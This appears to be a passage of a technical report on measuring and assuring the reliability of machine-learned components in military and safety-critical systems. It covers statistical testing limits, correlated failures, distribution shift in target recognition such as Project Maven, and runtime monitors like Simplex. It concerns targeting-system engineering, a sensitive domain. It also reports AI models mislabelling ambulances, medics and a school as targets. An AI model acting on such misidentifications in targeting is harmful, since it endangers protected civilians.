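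Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar result at NASA in the same year. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Littlewood and Strigini instead started from prior beliefs. They showed that if someone knows only that a system has run for a certain time without failing, the chance that it will run for the same time again without failing is 50%. That person would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failing to have even odds of another billion.

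Both papers examined ways around the problem. One is to repair each fault that testing finds and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli did this for a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed faults. By that trend, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults in all, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini add that a repair can introduce a new fault, so the repaired program must complete a new run without failures before anyone can be confident in it. Learned components have the same problem, because retraining can change millions of parameters at once.

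Another way is to have three teams write the same program separately and let the three versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs and they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But different programmers find the same inputs difficult. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than would occur if the versions failed independently. Testers would have to measure the rate of shared failures directly, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

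Faster testing helps more. Butler and Finelli calculate that 1.3 years of testing could show that a system that receives one input a day meets their target, if each test took a tenth of a second. A learned classifier can similarly process recorded images much faster than a camera takes them. But the images need correct labels. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, the test can't show an error rate of one in a million, however many images it includes. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, argue more generally that simulation provides many more trials, but the main doubt is then whether the simulator and the method of judging the answers are trustworthy.

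Civil aviation has never established how much testing shows that failures are rare for ordinary software. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains that civil aviation guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities for software and instead require a more rigorous development process where failures would be more serious. The general industrial standard, IEC 61508, highly recommends statistical testing for software at the top safety level. But as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out, the standard also recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

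The 1993 results describe a limit on what people can learn from testing a system before it enters service, but they don't show that the system is unreliable. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that other researchers had wrongly credited them with a fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, when the limit depends on the system and the evidence. Evidence from design and earlier use can support a stronger claim than testing alone, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) discusses for self-driving cars.

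### Is the gap to ten nines a theorem?

The National Academies offer no proof for their judgement that statistical learning alone essentially cannot close the gap between 95% and 99.99999999% reliability. The 1993 results don't prove it either, since they concern demonstrating reliability rather than achieving it, and they apply equally to handwritten software. A learned model can be perfect on an easy task. For example, the three-parameter radar classifier could label every track correctly if all hostile tracks were faster than 400 metres per second and all harmless ones slower than 250.

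There is good evidence for the committee's view on harder tasks. Engineers often find that a model's error rate falls in a regular way as the amount of training data grows. If each tenfold increase in data halves the error rate, going from 5% to one in ten billion takes about 29 halvings, and so about 10²⁹ times as much data. If the error rate instead falls tenfold with each hundredfold increase, the same improvement still takes more than 10¹⁷ times as much. Rates of improvement vary between tasks, so these calculations don't prove the committee's view.

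Part of the claim can be proved. If a distant truck and a distant rocket launcher sometimes produce exactly the same image, any program that sees only that image must be wrong about one of them. Better training can't remove these errors, though a better sensor might.

The word "alone" matters because a system can combine many outputs and be much more reliable than any one of them. Carchidi uses the committee's report to argue for neuro-symbolic AI. The gap is a good reason to give learned components some kind of support, but it doesn't show that a neuro-symbolic system would reach ten nines. Demonstrating that by testing alone would still take about 30 billion trials.

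### Failures that come together

The 3/p rule can be badly wrong if failures cluster. Suppose a classifier gets every track wrong in fog and every track right in clear weather, and one day in 100 is foggy. Its failure rate is 1%. A tester who runs it on 1,000 tracks a day for ten days has a 90% chance of seeing no fog and therefore no failures. If she treats the tracks as 10,000 independent trials, she will claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.03%. But she has only ten independent trials, one for each day, so she can claim with the same confidence only that failures occur on fewer than about 26% of days.

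*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) finds that assuming tests are independent can make assessments "extremely optimistic", because a program with an unacceptable failure rate can still be very likely to pass a long test. Their companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), describes how failures cluster. A vehicle may enter conditions it can't handle and stay in them for some time, or one failure may corrupt the program's memory and cause others.

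They also found that in some cases a test without failures gives less confidence than a test with a few. The fog example suggests why. The tester would see ten perfect days before the first foggy one, even if fog causes many failures at once. A few isolated errors on different days would be evidence that failures come one at a time, in which case she could learn a lot from her 10,000 trials.

If trials are partly related, testers can roughly correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of trials in each group and r is the correlation within a group. For example, suppose a drone films 100 trucks for 30 frames each. With a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 frames count as about 194 independent ones. If none contains an error, the tester can claim an error rate below about 1.5%, rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 independent frames would support.

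### Where to spend a limited test budget

Test cases also have to match the conditions of use. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines two testers checking a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94% accuracy, while the other uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. In Germany, where there are about four cats for every three dogs, the program would be right 90.7% of the time. Both testers could have got this figure by weighting their results for each animal by how common it is there.

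A random sample needs no weighting but includes few rare cases. If 1% of radar tracks are in a civil air corridor, a random sample of 3,000 will include about 30 of them. Even if the classifier gets all 30 right, the tester can claim only that its error rate in the corridor is below about 10%. She should test extra corridor tracks and give them less weight when she calculates the overall error rate.

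How many extra depends on the harm. To estimate the average harm per use as precisely as possible, she should make the number of tests in each condition proportional to

w × c × √(e(1 − e))

where w is the share of cases that occur in that condition, c is the harm from an error there and e is a rough guess at the error rate. Suppose an error in the corridor is 99 times as harmful as one over open sea, and she expects similar error rates. Corridor tracks should then get half the tests, although they are only 1% of the traffic.

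The National Academies similarly recommend that, throughout development, engineers list the scenarios a system will encounter and set stricter error targets where errors would do more harm. Ordinary training works against this because it can reduce total errors by doing better on common cases and worse on rare ones. The committee adds that engineers cannot fully check some assumptions before deployment, such as whether known examples of unusual objects are typical of those the system will encounter.

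Test designers also have to cover combinations of conditions. Ten factors, such as weather, terrain and camera angle, with three settings each give 59,049 combinations. Pairwise testing covers every pair of settings in fewer than 20 tests. This finds faults well, but Wiesbrock objects that it can't give a valid estimate of how often a system fails, because it ignores how common each combination is. He proposes that engineers describe how often each condition occurs and how conditions depend on one another, and let a program draw test cases in those proportions. This is easier to do for a railway, his main example, than for a war, in which the enemy chooses some of the conditions.

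Searching for failures also does not show how often they occur. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives the example of a search that finds a combination of altitude, descent rate and terrain for which a cockpit warning comes too late. The developers now know that the warning can fail, but not whether it fails more often than the requirement allows. If the search had found nothing, they would still not know whether the warning met the requirement.

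### From a runway hazard to a single image

The developer of a neural network can't tell from a requirement such as "at most one dangerous failure in 1,000 hours" what accuracy to aim for. Pai shows how to derive the target accuracy for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. A camera takes pictures, a neural network looks for the sign in each, and the system uses a simple rule to decide whether to confirm that the sign is there.

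1. The safety assessment rates a missing warning as a minor hazard, because the pilot is also watching for signs. Aviation guidance allows a minor hazard once in 1,000 flight hours.
2. Engineers draw a fault tree, a diagram of the component failures that could cause the hazard, and divide the allowance among them. The sign detector gets four failures in 10,000 flights. An average flight passes two signs, so Pai allows two failures in 10,000 taxi operations.
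3. The camera has to detect a sign from at most 85 metres away. At 30 knots, the aircraft covers about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and 20 while it brakes. This leaves a little over a second, in which the network examines 12 images.
4. The rule confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six of the 12 images. The detector therefore fails if the network misses it in seven or more.

If the network misses a sign in any one image with probability m, and the misses are independent, the probability of failure is

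P(7 or more misses) = Σ C(12, i) × mⁱ × (1 − m)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the 12 images. This equals two in 10,000 when m is about 12.4%. Pai sets the requirement a little lower, at 10%, which gives a failure probability of about one in 20,000. So a network that misses one image in ten could be part of a system that misses very few signs.

Pai then calculates how many test images would show that the measured miss rate is close to the true one. He uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution of images:

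n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest acceptable difference between the two rates and δ is the chance of exceeding it. He sets ε to 0.012, half the distance between 10% and 12.4%, and δ to 0.001. These values require 26,393 independent images. This is a worst-case figure, and he notes that other methods could give a smaller one.

The weak point of Pai's calculation is its assumption that misses are independent. The 12 images show the same sign within about a second, so mud on the sign could hide it in all of them. If every miss came in a group of 12, a network with a 10% miss rate would fail to confirm one sign in ten, which is 500 times the allowed rate. Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent and says that engineers can use his model to set the requirement but not to verify it. Engineers should therefore also test the detector on whole approaches to signs. By the 3/p rule,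 about 15,000 independent approaches without a missed sign would be enough to show that it meets the allowed rate. The calculation also leaves out false alarms, which would need a separate limit.

### What rate does the task need?

Many military uses don't need anything close to aviation reliability. The tolerable failure rate depends on how often people use the system and how much harm each failure does:

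tolerable failure rate = tolerated harm per year / (uses per year × average harm per failure)

The following examples use invented figures.

| Use | Uses per year | Harm per failure | Tolerated harm per year | Tolerable failure rate | Trials needed, with no failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting wear while mechanics still inspect every part | 100,000 | $500 | $1 million | 2% | 149 |
| Landing small unmanned drones in empty areas | 10,000 | One drone | 20 drones | 0.2% | 1,497 |
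| Labelling airliners near a warship that may fire | 100,000 | 200 deaths | 0.2 deaths, or one airliner in 1,000 years | One in 100 million | About 300 million |

An air force could test the forecasts and the landings properly in a few months. The navy could not run 300 million realistic trials, but the classifier doesn't have to meet the whole requirement alone. If a separate check of aircraft transponders stopped 999 of every 1,000 wrong decisions to fire, the classifier could be wrong as often as once in 100,000 times, and 300,000 trials would be enough. This works only if the check doesn't tend to fail in the same cases as the classifier. Runtime monitors can also reduce how reliable a learned component has to be.

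The British nuclear industry took this approach with ordinary software. According to Littlewood and Strigini, its guidelines told engineers never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that required a lower rate needed separate safety mechanisms. Ashmore (2014), of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but probably not practical in all. He warns that, where measurement is possible, engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

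Armed forces also have to consider the harm of not using a system. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because sophisticated technology protects its users from the enemy but is more likely to contain faults. A ship's missile-defence classifier that fails once in 1,000 attacks could save many lives if the crew alone would fail once in 10. This argument is strongest when the system protects the same people who bear the risk of a fault, and weaker for people such as an airliner's passengers, who gain nothing from the ship's defence.

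Testers also have to repeat the calculation when a system is used more often. If the drone fleet goes from 10,000 landings a year to 100,000 and the air force still accepts only 20 losses, the tolerable rate falls to 0.02% and the test needs about 15,000 landings without a crash. The air force might reasonably accept more losses from a larger fleet, but it would be harder to justify accepting more civilian deaths because a targeting system had become cheap enough to use ten times as often.

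## What happens when conditions differ from the test?

A failure rate measured in tests applies only to conditions like those of the tests. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train and test a model and the data it receives in use. Such a shift can make a good classifier useless without any change to the software, and its confidence scores may be as high as before.

### Why confidence can stay high

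The radar classifier from the earlier examples computes z = −9 + 0.03 × speed + 0.05 × rate of descent and turns z into a probability p that the track is hostile. Suppose all its example tracks were airliners and missiles that flew faster than 200 metres per second. The enemy now sends propeller-driven attack drones, which cruise at about 50 metres per second.

1. The radar measures a speed of 50 metres per second and no descent.
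2. The formula gives z = −7.5. It contains no step that checks whether any example had a similar speed.
3. This makes p about 0.0006, so the classifier labels the drone "not hostile" with 99.94% confidence.

Slower tracks in the examples were more often harmless, and the formula extends that trend in a straight line to speeds for which nobody collected data. Its confidence depends on a track's distance from the boundary where p is 0.5, not on its distance from the examples. Matthias Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that neural networks built from the most common type of unit have a similar flaw. As an input moves away from the data in almost any direction, the network's confidence approaches 100%. Calibration doesn't prevent this, because engineers check it on the test data.

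Shift can also occur when the inputs look familiar. Suppose allied fighters start to pass the ship at 500 metres per second, a speed at which every example was a missile. They get p = 0.998. If x stands for the radar readings and y for the true identity, then

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

The drones change the mix of readings, P(x), while the fighters mainly change what a given reading means, P(y | x). A program that flags unusual readings could therefore detect the drones but would miss the fighters.

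### A missile seen from above

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a US Air Force intelligence official, described a trial of an experimental target recognition program. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. It was right about 25% of the time on data from a second sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above.

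After the conditions changed, the program's accuracy was 25%, but its confidence was 90%. A user who believed the program would have expected about ten wrong answers in every hundred and got 75. People sometimes retell this as a fall in accuracy from 90% to 25%, but Simpson gave no accuracy figure for the original conditions.

The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the trial can't show which of them made performance worse. Shaya (2026) isolated the effect of angle in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, using images of 40 types of civilian vehicle from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which combines echoes received along a flight path into a picture. Shaya trained each network on 230 images of each type, then tested it at angles missing from those images.

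| Gap to the nearest training angle | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (one training angle) | 83–89% |
| 15° | 57% |
| 30° | 39% |
| 45° | 26% |

Training on images from more angles did not help when the total number of images stayed the same. A network trained only on images taken at 30° scored 71% on images taken at 45°, while one trained on the same number of images, split between 15° and 30°, scored 64%. Guessing would score 2.5%. So an air force that can collect only a few images should collect them from the angle its sensors will use, if it knows that angle.

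Adding training images from a missing angle for most vehicle types can also reduce accuracy on the types that still lack them. When Shaya did this with a 45° gap between the training and test angles, accuracy on the remaining types fell from 22.4% to 9.0%. The network classified most of their images as types it had been trained on from the test angle. A military image library with complete coverage of common vehicles could likewise reduce accuracy on a rare vehicle with incomplete coverage.

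### Desert, jungle and snow

Shaya also trained a network on vehicles standing on sandstone and bare soil. It identified the vehicle in 96.8% of held-out images from those scenes, but only 22.8% from factory, urban and woodland scenes. To find out why, Shaya blanked out the vehicles and trained the network on the background alone. It still scored 75.6% on the familiar scenes, but only 6.9% on the new ones. It could score that well on the familiar scenes because particular vehicles tended to appear on particular ground.

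A network given only a square around each vehicle scored 30.8% on the new scenes. The background therefore caused some of the original network's errors, but cropping the images recovered only eight points of the 74-point drop. Some of the remaining loss may come from the ground still visible inside the square.

Project Maven had the same trouble in war. Its first users, special operators in Somalia in 2017, found the software useless and disconnected it. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's book on Maven, says the software later helped them at times, but more than half its detections were still wrong. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a report that the software was about 80% accurate a week after combat trials began. The two figures could both be right if the 80% is the share of objects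 the software found, rather than the share of its detections that were correct.

Models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30% of the time in the Philippines, where the background was green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground, according to *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book. Manson told The Wire China that in Ukraine in 2022, Maven's models could not recognise objects in snow or tell intact tanks from tanks without turrets. Detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. American staff collected satellite images of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv and got the vendors to retrain the models, and the scores then began to recover.

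*NYT*, a Kyiv Independent article (York, 2024), cites Bloomberg's report that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, or 30% in snow. The article has no figure for soldiers in snow, so it can't show whether people cope better with the change.

These figures are historical. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, shows how widely the armed forces now use the platform, but not how well its image recognition works. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that target recognition is only one of many feeds into the platform. Manson gave no new percentage in her June 2026 interview, but said that accuracy in recognising Chinese vessels was still lower than anyone would want, despite an enormous amount of data, and that a drop of spray on a boat's only camera could disrupt tracking. In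 Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, she says that target recognition on board drones "has not been successful", partly because the algorithms arrived late and were hard to fit to different drones.

In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, the European researchers Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of object detectors trained on civilian pictures. The test used 3,316 frames of military footage from France and Norway, some with snow, rain or partly hidden vehicles. The detectors only had to find people and vehicles, not tell a tank from a car, and the best reached an average precision of nearly 30%. This measure combines missed objects and false alarms over all thresholds, so it isn't comparable with Maven's percentages. Extra training on drone footage of Chinese cities improved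 detection in aerial footage but worsened it in footage taken from the ground. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that developers still need training images from military settings.

### Have larger models solved it?

Training on more varied images should cover more of the conditions a model will meet, and larger detectors generally did better in the European tests. But Shaya found no benefit from SARATR-X, a large model pre-trained on about 180,000 radar images. It scored 16.8% on the new scenes, against 22.8% for a network pre-trained on ordinary photographs. The creators of the image set had found SARATR-X slightly ahead, at 19.5% to 16.5%, so the ranking depends on details of the training. None of these scores would be acceptable in a targeting system. SARATR-X also relied more on the background. Under standard test conditions but with the vehicles blanked out, it scored four to six percentage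 points higher than the other network.

Some tests of newer models hardly vary the conditions. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) trains a model that handles text and images on radar pictures taken at 17° and tests it on pictures taken at 15°. The pictures come from MSTAR, a standard dataset of military vehicles on which networks have scored about 99% for years. Shaya's network reached 73% on MSTAR even with the vehicles blanked out.

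General models such as Claude and GPT have learned from a much wider range of material. In November 2026 the research firm Vals AI tested 14 current general models on simulated drone views of eastern Ukraine, real drone footage and satellite images. *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*, a report by the Albanian news site Albeu, says that some models repeatedly marked ambulances and medics as targets. In satellite images of the Iranian city of Minab, where a primary school stands next to a military compound, Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a military target in 69% of runs. Results differed widely between developers.

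Vals AI did not compare familiar conditions with unfamiliar ones, so its results don't show how much a change in conditions worsens these models' performance. The models may have recognised what was in the images but misjudged who is protected. Still, broad training did not make them reliable at telling civilians from targets.

*Sensing the Threat* (Pierson, 2026) takes a more favourable view. Pierson, a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which oversees part of Maven, argues that computer vision is mature and that institutions hold it back. Her main examples are programs that detect changes in images or track objects and leave the interpretation to analysts. She warns that models trained on fixed data can quickly become obsolete for targeting, which may require telling a T-72 tank from a T-90. Both views fit the evidence, since a detector that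 is unfit to aim a weapon can still help an analyst narrow a search.

### Slow change and a choosing enemy

Some changes are too gradual for anyone to notice, unlike the arrival of a new sensor, which has a known date. Suppose an air force trains a model to forecast wear on engines with fewer than 2,000 flight hours. After a few years, most of its engines have flown more than 3,000. Each month's engines look much like those of the month before, so no single batch of data seems unusual.

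An enemy, however, may deliberately create conditions in which the model does badly. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) distinguishes adapting to new sensors and imaging conditions from withstanding jamming and other deliberate interference. Good results in bad weather are therefore weak evidence that a model will resist deception. The difference also affects which figure a commander should look at, as the following invented test of a vehicle detector shows.

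| Situation | Vehicles in the test | Correctly identified | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 7,000 | 6,860 | 98% |
| Clear night | 2,000 | 1,900 | 95% |
| Rain by day | 900 | 828 | 92% |
| Fog at dawn | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,628 | 96% |

The 96% average is correct for this mix of conditions. If the unit moves to a valley where 30% of sightings happen in fog at dawn, the average falls to 80%, even though the detector performs as well as before in each situation. If an enemy learns of the weakness and moves only in fog at dawn, accuracy falls to 40%. Against such an enemy, the lowest accuracy in the table matters more than the average.

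### CUBICS and the foggy dawn

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a method that keeps these figures separate. It works as follows.

1. Engineers list conditions that may affect the component, such as weather and light. Each combination is a situation.
2. The program counts successes r and failures s in each situation.
3. It estimates the success rate as (r + 1) / (r + s + 2). It also reports an uncertainty of 2 / (r + s + 2), which is 1 with no data and shrinks as data arrive.
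4. It weights the estimates by how often each situation occurs to get an overall figure.

The program can count failures even when the situation is uncertain. If it estimates an 80% chance of rain and a failure occurs, it adds 0.8 of a failure to the count for rainy conditions and 0.2 to the count for dry ones. The evidence can come from tests or from shadow mode, in which engineers record a system's outputs but nobody acts on them.

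Herd and colleagues tried the method on a detector of people in road images. The detector found 16,101 of 24,650 people (65%) overall and did about as well in clear daylight, but it found only five of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. For those foggy conditions, the method estimates a 25% success rate with an uncertainty of 0.083, compared with an uncertainty of 0.0005 for clear daylight.

The detector is probably worse at finding people in fog, unless most of the 22 people in the foggy test appeared in the same few images. It found five of them, and the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 8% to 45%, well below the overall 65%. The guidelines are too generous in treating this mainly as a case that needs more testing. CUBICS is more useful for a truck at night in fog, which occurred once and was missed. Dividing successes by trials gives 0%, while CUBICS gives 33% with an uncertainty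 of 0.67, which is a clear sign that the 33% means little.

The method is less reliable when the conditions are identified wrongly. When Herd and colleagues deliberately labelled some clear-day results as foggy dawn, the foggy-dawn estimate rose, because there were only 22 real cases to outweigh them. A bigger problem is that when there are many conditions, most combinations have almost no data. Conditions that nobody listed have no estimate at all, yet the overall figure is calculated as if the list were complete.

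### Deciding when not to answer

Results for each situation can help define an operating envelope, the conditions in which there is evidence that a system works. For the hypothetical vehicle detector, the envelope might include clear weather and daytime rain, one type of camera, and camera angles between 30° and 45°, but exclude fog. Software can enforce some of these limits. A drone can measure its camera angle, so a simple rule can switch the detector off outside the permitted range. It is harder to check automatically whether the enemy has brought a new type of vehicle.

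A single number is also not enough to describe the limits. Shaya's network trained at 45° scored 72% at 30° but only 42% at 60°, so an envelope of "within 15° of the training angle" would include both a fairly good case and a bad one.

In the United States, NGA has begun to put such evidence in a standard form. DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024) reported the start of the pilot. MeriTalk later reported that NGA had accredited two models, one of them from Maven, and had introduced a standard model card, a short document describing a model's purpose, training and test results. The card would be a natural place to state the envelope.

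A further defence is to have the program abstain when its confidence is low. The radar classifier could be set to answer only when p is below 0.1 or above 0.9. It would then refer the airliner in the emergency descent, at 0.62, to the crew. But it would also refer the ordinary airliner at 0.18 and the slow cruise missile at 0.77, both of which it had labelled correctly. It would still label the attack drone harmless, because p = 0.0006 counts as confident. In the Air Force trial, a rule to abstain below 80% confidence would have stopped few of the wrong answers if most were given with about the 90% confidence that Simpson described.

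Engineers can instead add a separate program that detects unfamiliar inputs. For the radar, it could measure the distance between a new track and the nearest example. The drone's speed differs from the nearest example's by 150 metres per second, so the program would flag it. Images are harder, because two photographs of the same tank can differ in almost every pixel. One approach is to compare the values the network computes inside its layers, but these may hardly change if the network ignores the part of the image that is new. Another is to train a model to estimate how probable an image is. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues showed in 2018 that this can fail. Their models, trained on photographs of animals and vehicles, rated pictures of house numbers as more probable than new photographs of animals and vehicles.

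Such a detector also raises false alarms, which can easily outnumber the correct warnings if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Its detection rate is uncertain because testers can measure it only on the kinds of unfamiliar input they thought to try. Whenever it flags a track, someone else has to decide what to do, and a crew under attack may not have time.

### Watching for change after deployment

Monitoring a fielded system can catch changes that its designers did not foresee. The easiest method is to compare recent inputs with the training data, for example by plotting the flight hours of this month's engines against those of the engines used in training. This doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so it can run continuously. But it doesn't show whether a change affects accuracy, and it doesn't detect allied fighters whose readings look like those of missiles.

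To measure accuracy, someone has to establish the truth for a sample of cases, and a small sample is slow to reveal a change. Suppose a detector's error rate doubles from 5% to 10%. A unit that checks 100 outputs a month and raises an alarm at ten or more errors has a 45% chance of missing the change in any given month. If it checks 500 outputs a month and raises an alarm at 35 or more errors, it will almost always notice the change, with about a 3% chance each month of a false alarm when nothing has changed.

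Analysts also need to review some footage in which the detector found nothing, because if they check only what it marked, they will never count the vehicles it missed. Combining old and new results can hide recent failures. If a detector was right in 95% of 10,000 earlier cases and then in only half of the next 500, its lifetime accuracy is still 93%. CUBICS has this flaw, as Herd and colleagues acknowledge, because it gives old and new evidence equal weight. A separate count of the latest 500 cases would show the drop to 50%.

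Once monitoring shows a real drop, the unit can narrow the envelope, switch the component off or ask for a retrained model. Retraining worked for Maven in Ukraine, but it took time, and Manson points out that models suited to the terrain and the enemy's weapons matter most in the opening days of a war. Pierson complains that approval processes freeze models and prevent rapid updates. Faster approval would help, but testers still have to check that the retrained model is as accurate as the old one in conditions that the old one handled well. If they label images from earlier campaigns in advance, they can run this check on every update within hours. They also have to collect and label some images of what the enemy has just changed before they know whether the update works.

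## How can fixed rules keep a learned component within limits?

For some hazards, engineers can prevent harm by adding a runtime monitor, a separate, simpler program that checks each output of the learned component. The monitor overrides any output that would break a fixed limit, such as a minimum height above the ground, so engineers don't need to know in advance which outputs will be wrong. Engineers call this runtime assurance, and its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and other researchers developed in the 1990s.

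### Stopping a truck before a wall

Suppose a neural network drives an uncrewed supply truck towards a wall. The software repeats these steps ten times a second.

1. The network proposes an acceleration.
2. A monitor measures the truck's speed and its distance from the wall.
3. The monitor calculates whether the truck could still stop in time after following the proposal for a tenth of a second.
4. If it could, the monitor passes the proposal on unchanged. If not, a backup controller takes over and brakes as hard as it can.

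The monitor has to look ahead because a system that is within its limits now may already be unable to stay within them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the constraint set, which contains every state currently within the system's limits, from the smaller safe set, which contains the states from which the backup can keep the system within those limits indefinitely. A car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set but not in the safe set.

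If the brakes slow the truck by 5 metres per second every second, it needs v²/10 metres to stop from speed v. With the wall at distance d, it is in the safe set when

h = 10d − v² ≥ 0

At 20 metres per second, the truck needs 40 metres. The monitor can't wait until exactly then, because the network might accelerate before the next check. If the truck can gain at most 2 metres per second every second, it could travel another 2 metres and reach 20.2 metres per second, from which it needs 40.8 metres to stop. A simple monitor therefore assumes the worst proposal and switches at about 42.8 metres. The general switching condition is:

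use the backup if h < ε

Here ε is the most h could fall before the next check. At this speed, ε is 28. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes this common method, which calculates the margin from the fastest possible change in the system's state and the time between checks.

If the calculation is right, the truck cannot hit the wall whatever the network proposes. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers therefore don't have to reverify the safety mechanism each time they change the main controller, which is a large advantage for a component that needs frequent retraining. The backup also doesn't have to do the truck's job, an asymmetry that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls fundamental to Simplex. A controller that only brakes will never deliver supplies, but engineers can verify it thoroughly.

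Runtime assurance suits military certification. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022) warns that learned functions typically fail some of the verification criteria for safety-critical aircraft software, so programme offices may have to develop special architectures for them. A monitor and backup that meet the ordinary criteria are an obvious candidate, though the document does not name runtime assurance.

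The guarantee depends on an accurate model of the truck. On ice, the brakes might slow it by only 2 metres per second every second, so it would need 100 metres to stop. A monitor that switched at 42.8 metres would let it hit the wall at about 15 metres per second. The engineer could assume ice all year round, but then the backup would start braking 104 metres from the wall on dry roads too. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) describes a design that reduces this conflict by choosing among several prepared backup controllers according to the conditions. The design kept a mobile robot safe during deliberately introduced faults and when a network trained to imitate another driver was in control.

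### Checking a backup in flight

A formula such as h = 10d − v² is hard to find for an aircraft among mountains. Instead, the aircraft's monitor can repeatedly simulate the backup's manoeuvre from the current position and check that the predicted path misses the ground. The simulation covers only a limited time, so the path must also end in a safe state, such as a stop for a truck or a circle clear of the terrain for a fixed-wing aircraft. Longer simulations let the aircraft go to more places, but errors in the measured position or the predicted path grow with time.

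Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, showed that even the backup controller can be an unverified neural network. At each step, their program simulates the main controller's next command followed by the backup's whole plan. If the result is safe, the program carries out the command and stores the plan. If not, it follows the last stored plan, which it has already checked. They proved that this prevents collisions in simulated groups of F-16s, although the networks sometimes output unsafe commands. The proof assumes that the simulation predicts the aircraft's motion correctly.

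Designers also have to decide when to return control to the learned controller. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional design, the backup stays in control forever. The supply truck would then stay parked in front of the wall. But if the monitor returns control as soon as h rises above ε, the truck may switch rapidly between the two controllers and wear out its brakes. A second, higher threshold for returning control prevents most of this switching. Phan and colleagues also retrain the network after a takeover so that it proposes fewer unsafe actions.

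### Gentler corrections

The Simplex truck drives on at full speed until it is 42.8 metres from the wall and then brakes as hard as it can. A control barrier function makes smaller corrections earlier. It uses the same h, but limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

The engineer chooses the positive number γ. Far from the wall, h is large and may fall quickly, but as h approaches zero it has to stop falling. For the truck, dh/dt is −10v − 2va, where a is the acceleration. With γ = 1, the condition becomes

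a ≤ h/(2v) − 5

At 20 metres per second, this gives the following limits.

| Distance from the wall | h | Highest acceleration allowed (m/s²) | Effect on the truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 600 | 10 | None, since it can't accelerate that hard |
| 60 m | 200 | 0 | It may keep its speed but not accelerate |
| 50 m | 100 | −2.5 | It must brake at half strength |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 | It must brake fully |

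At each step, the program applies the allowed acceleration closest to the one the network proposed. Hobbs and colleagues say that this gives smooth control and avoids the rapid alternation that Simplex can cause, though it needs more computing power. Jäger and colleagues, however, list such alternation among the drawbacks of filters that optimise during operation. The control is smooth in theory but may not be in practice, because a real filter works in steps from noisy measurements.

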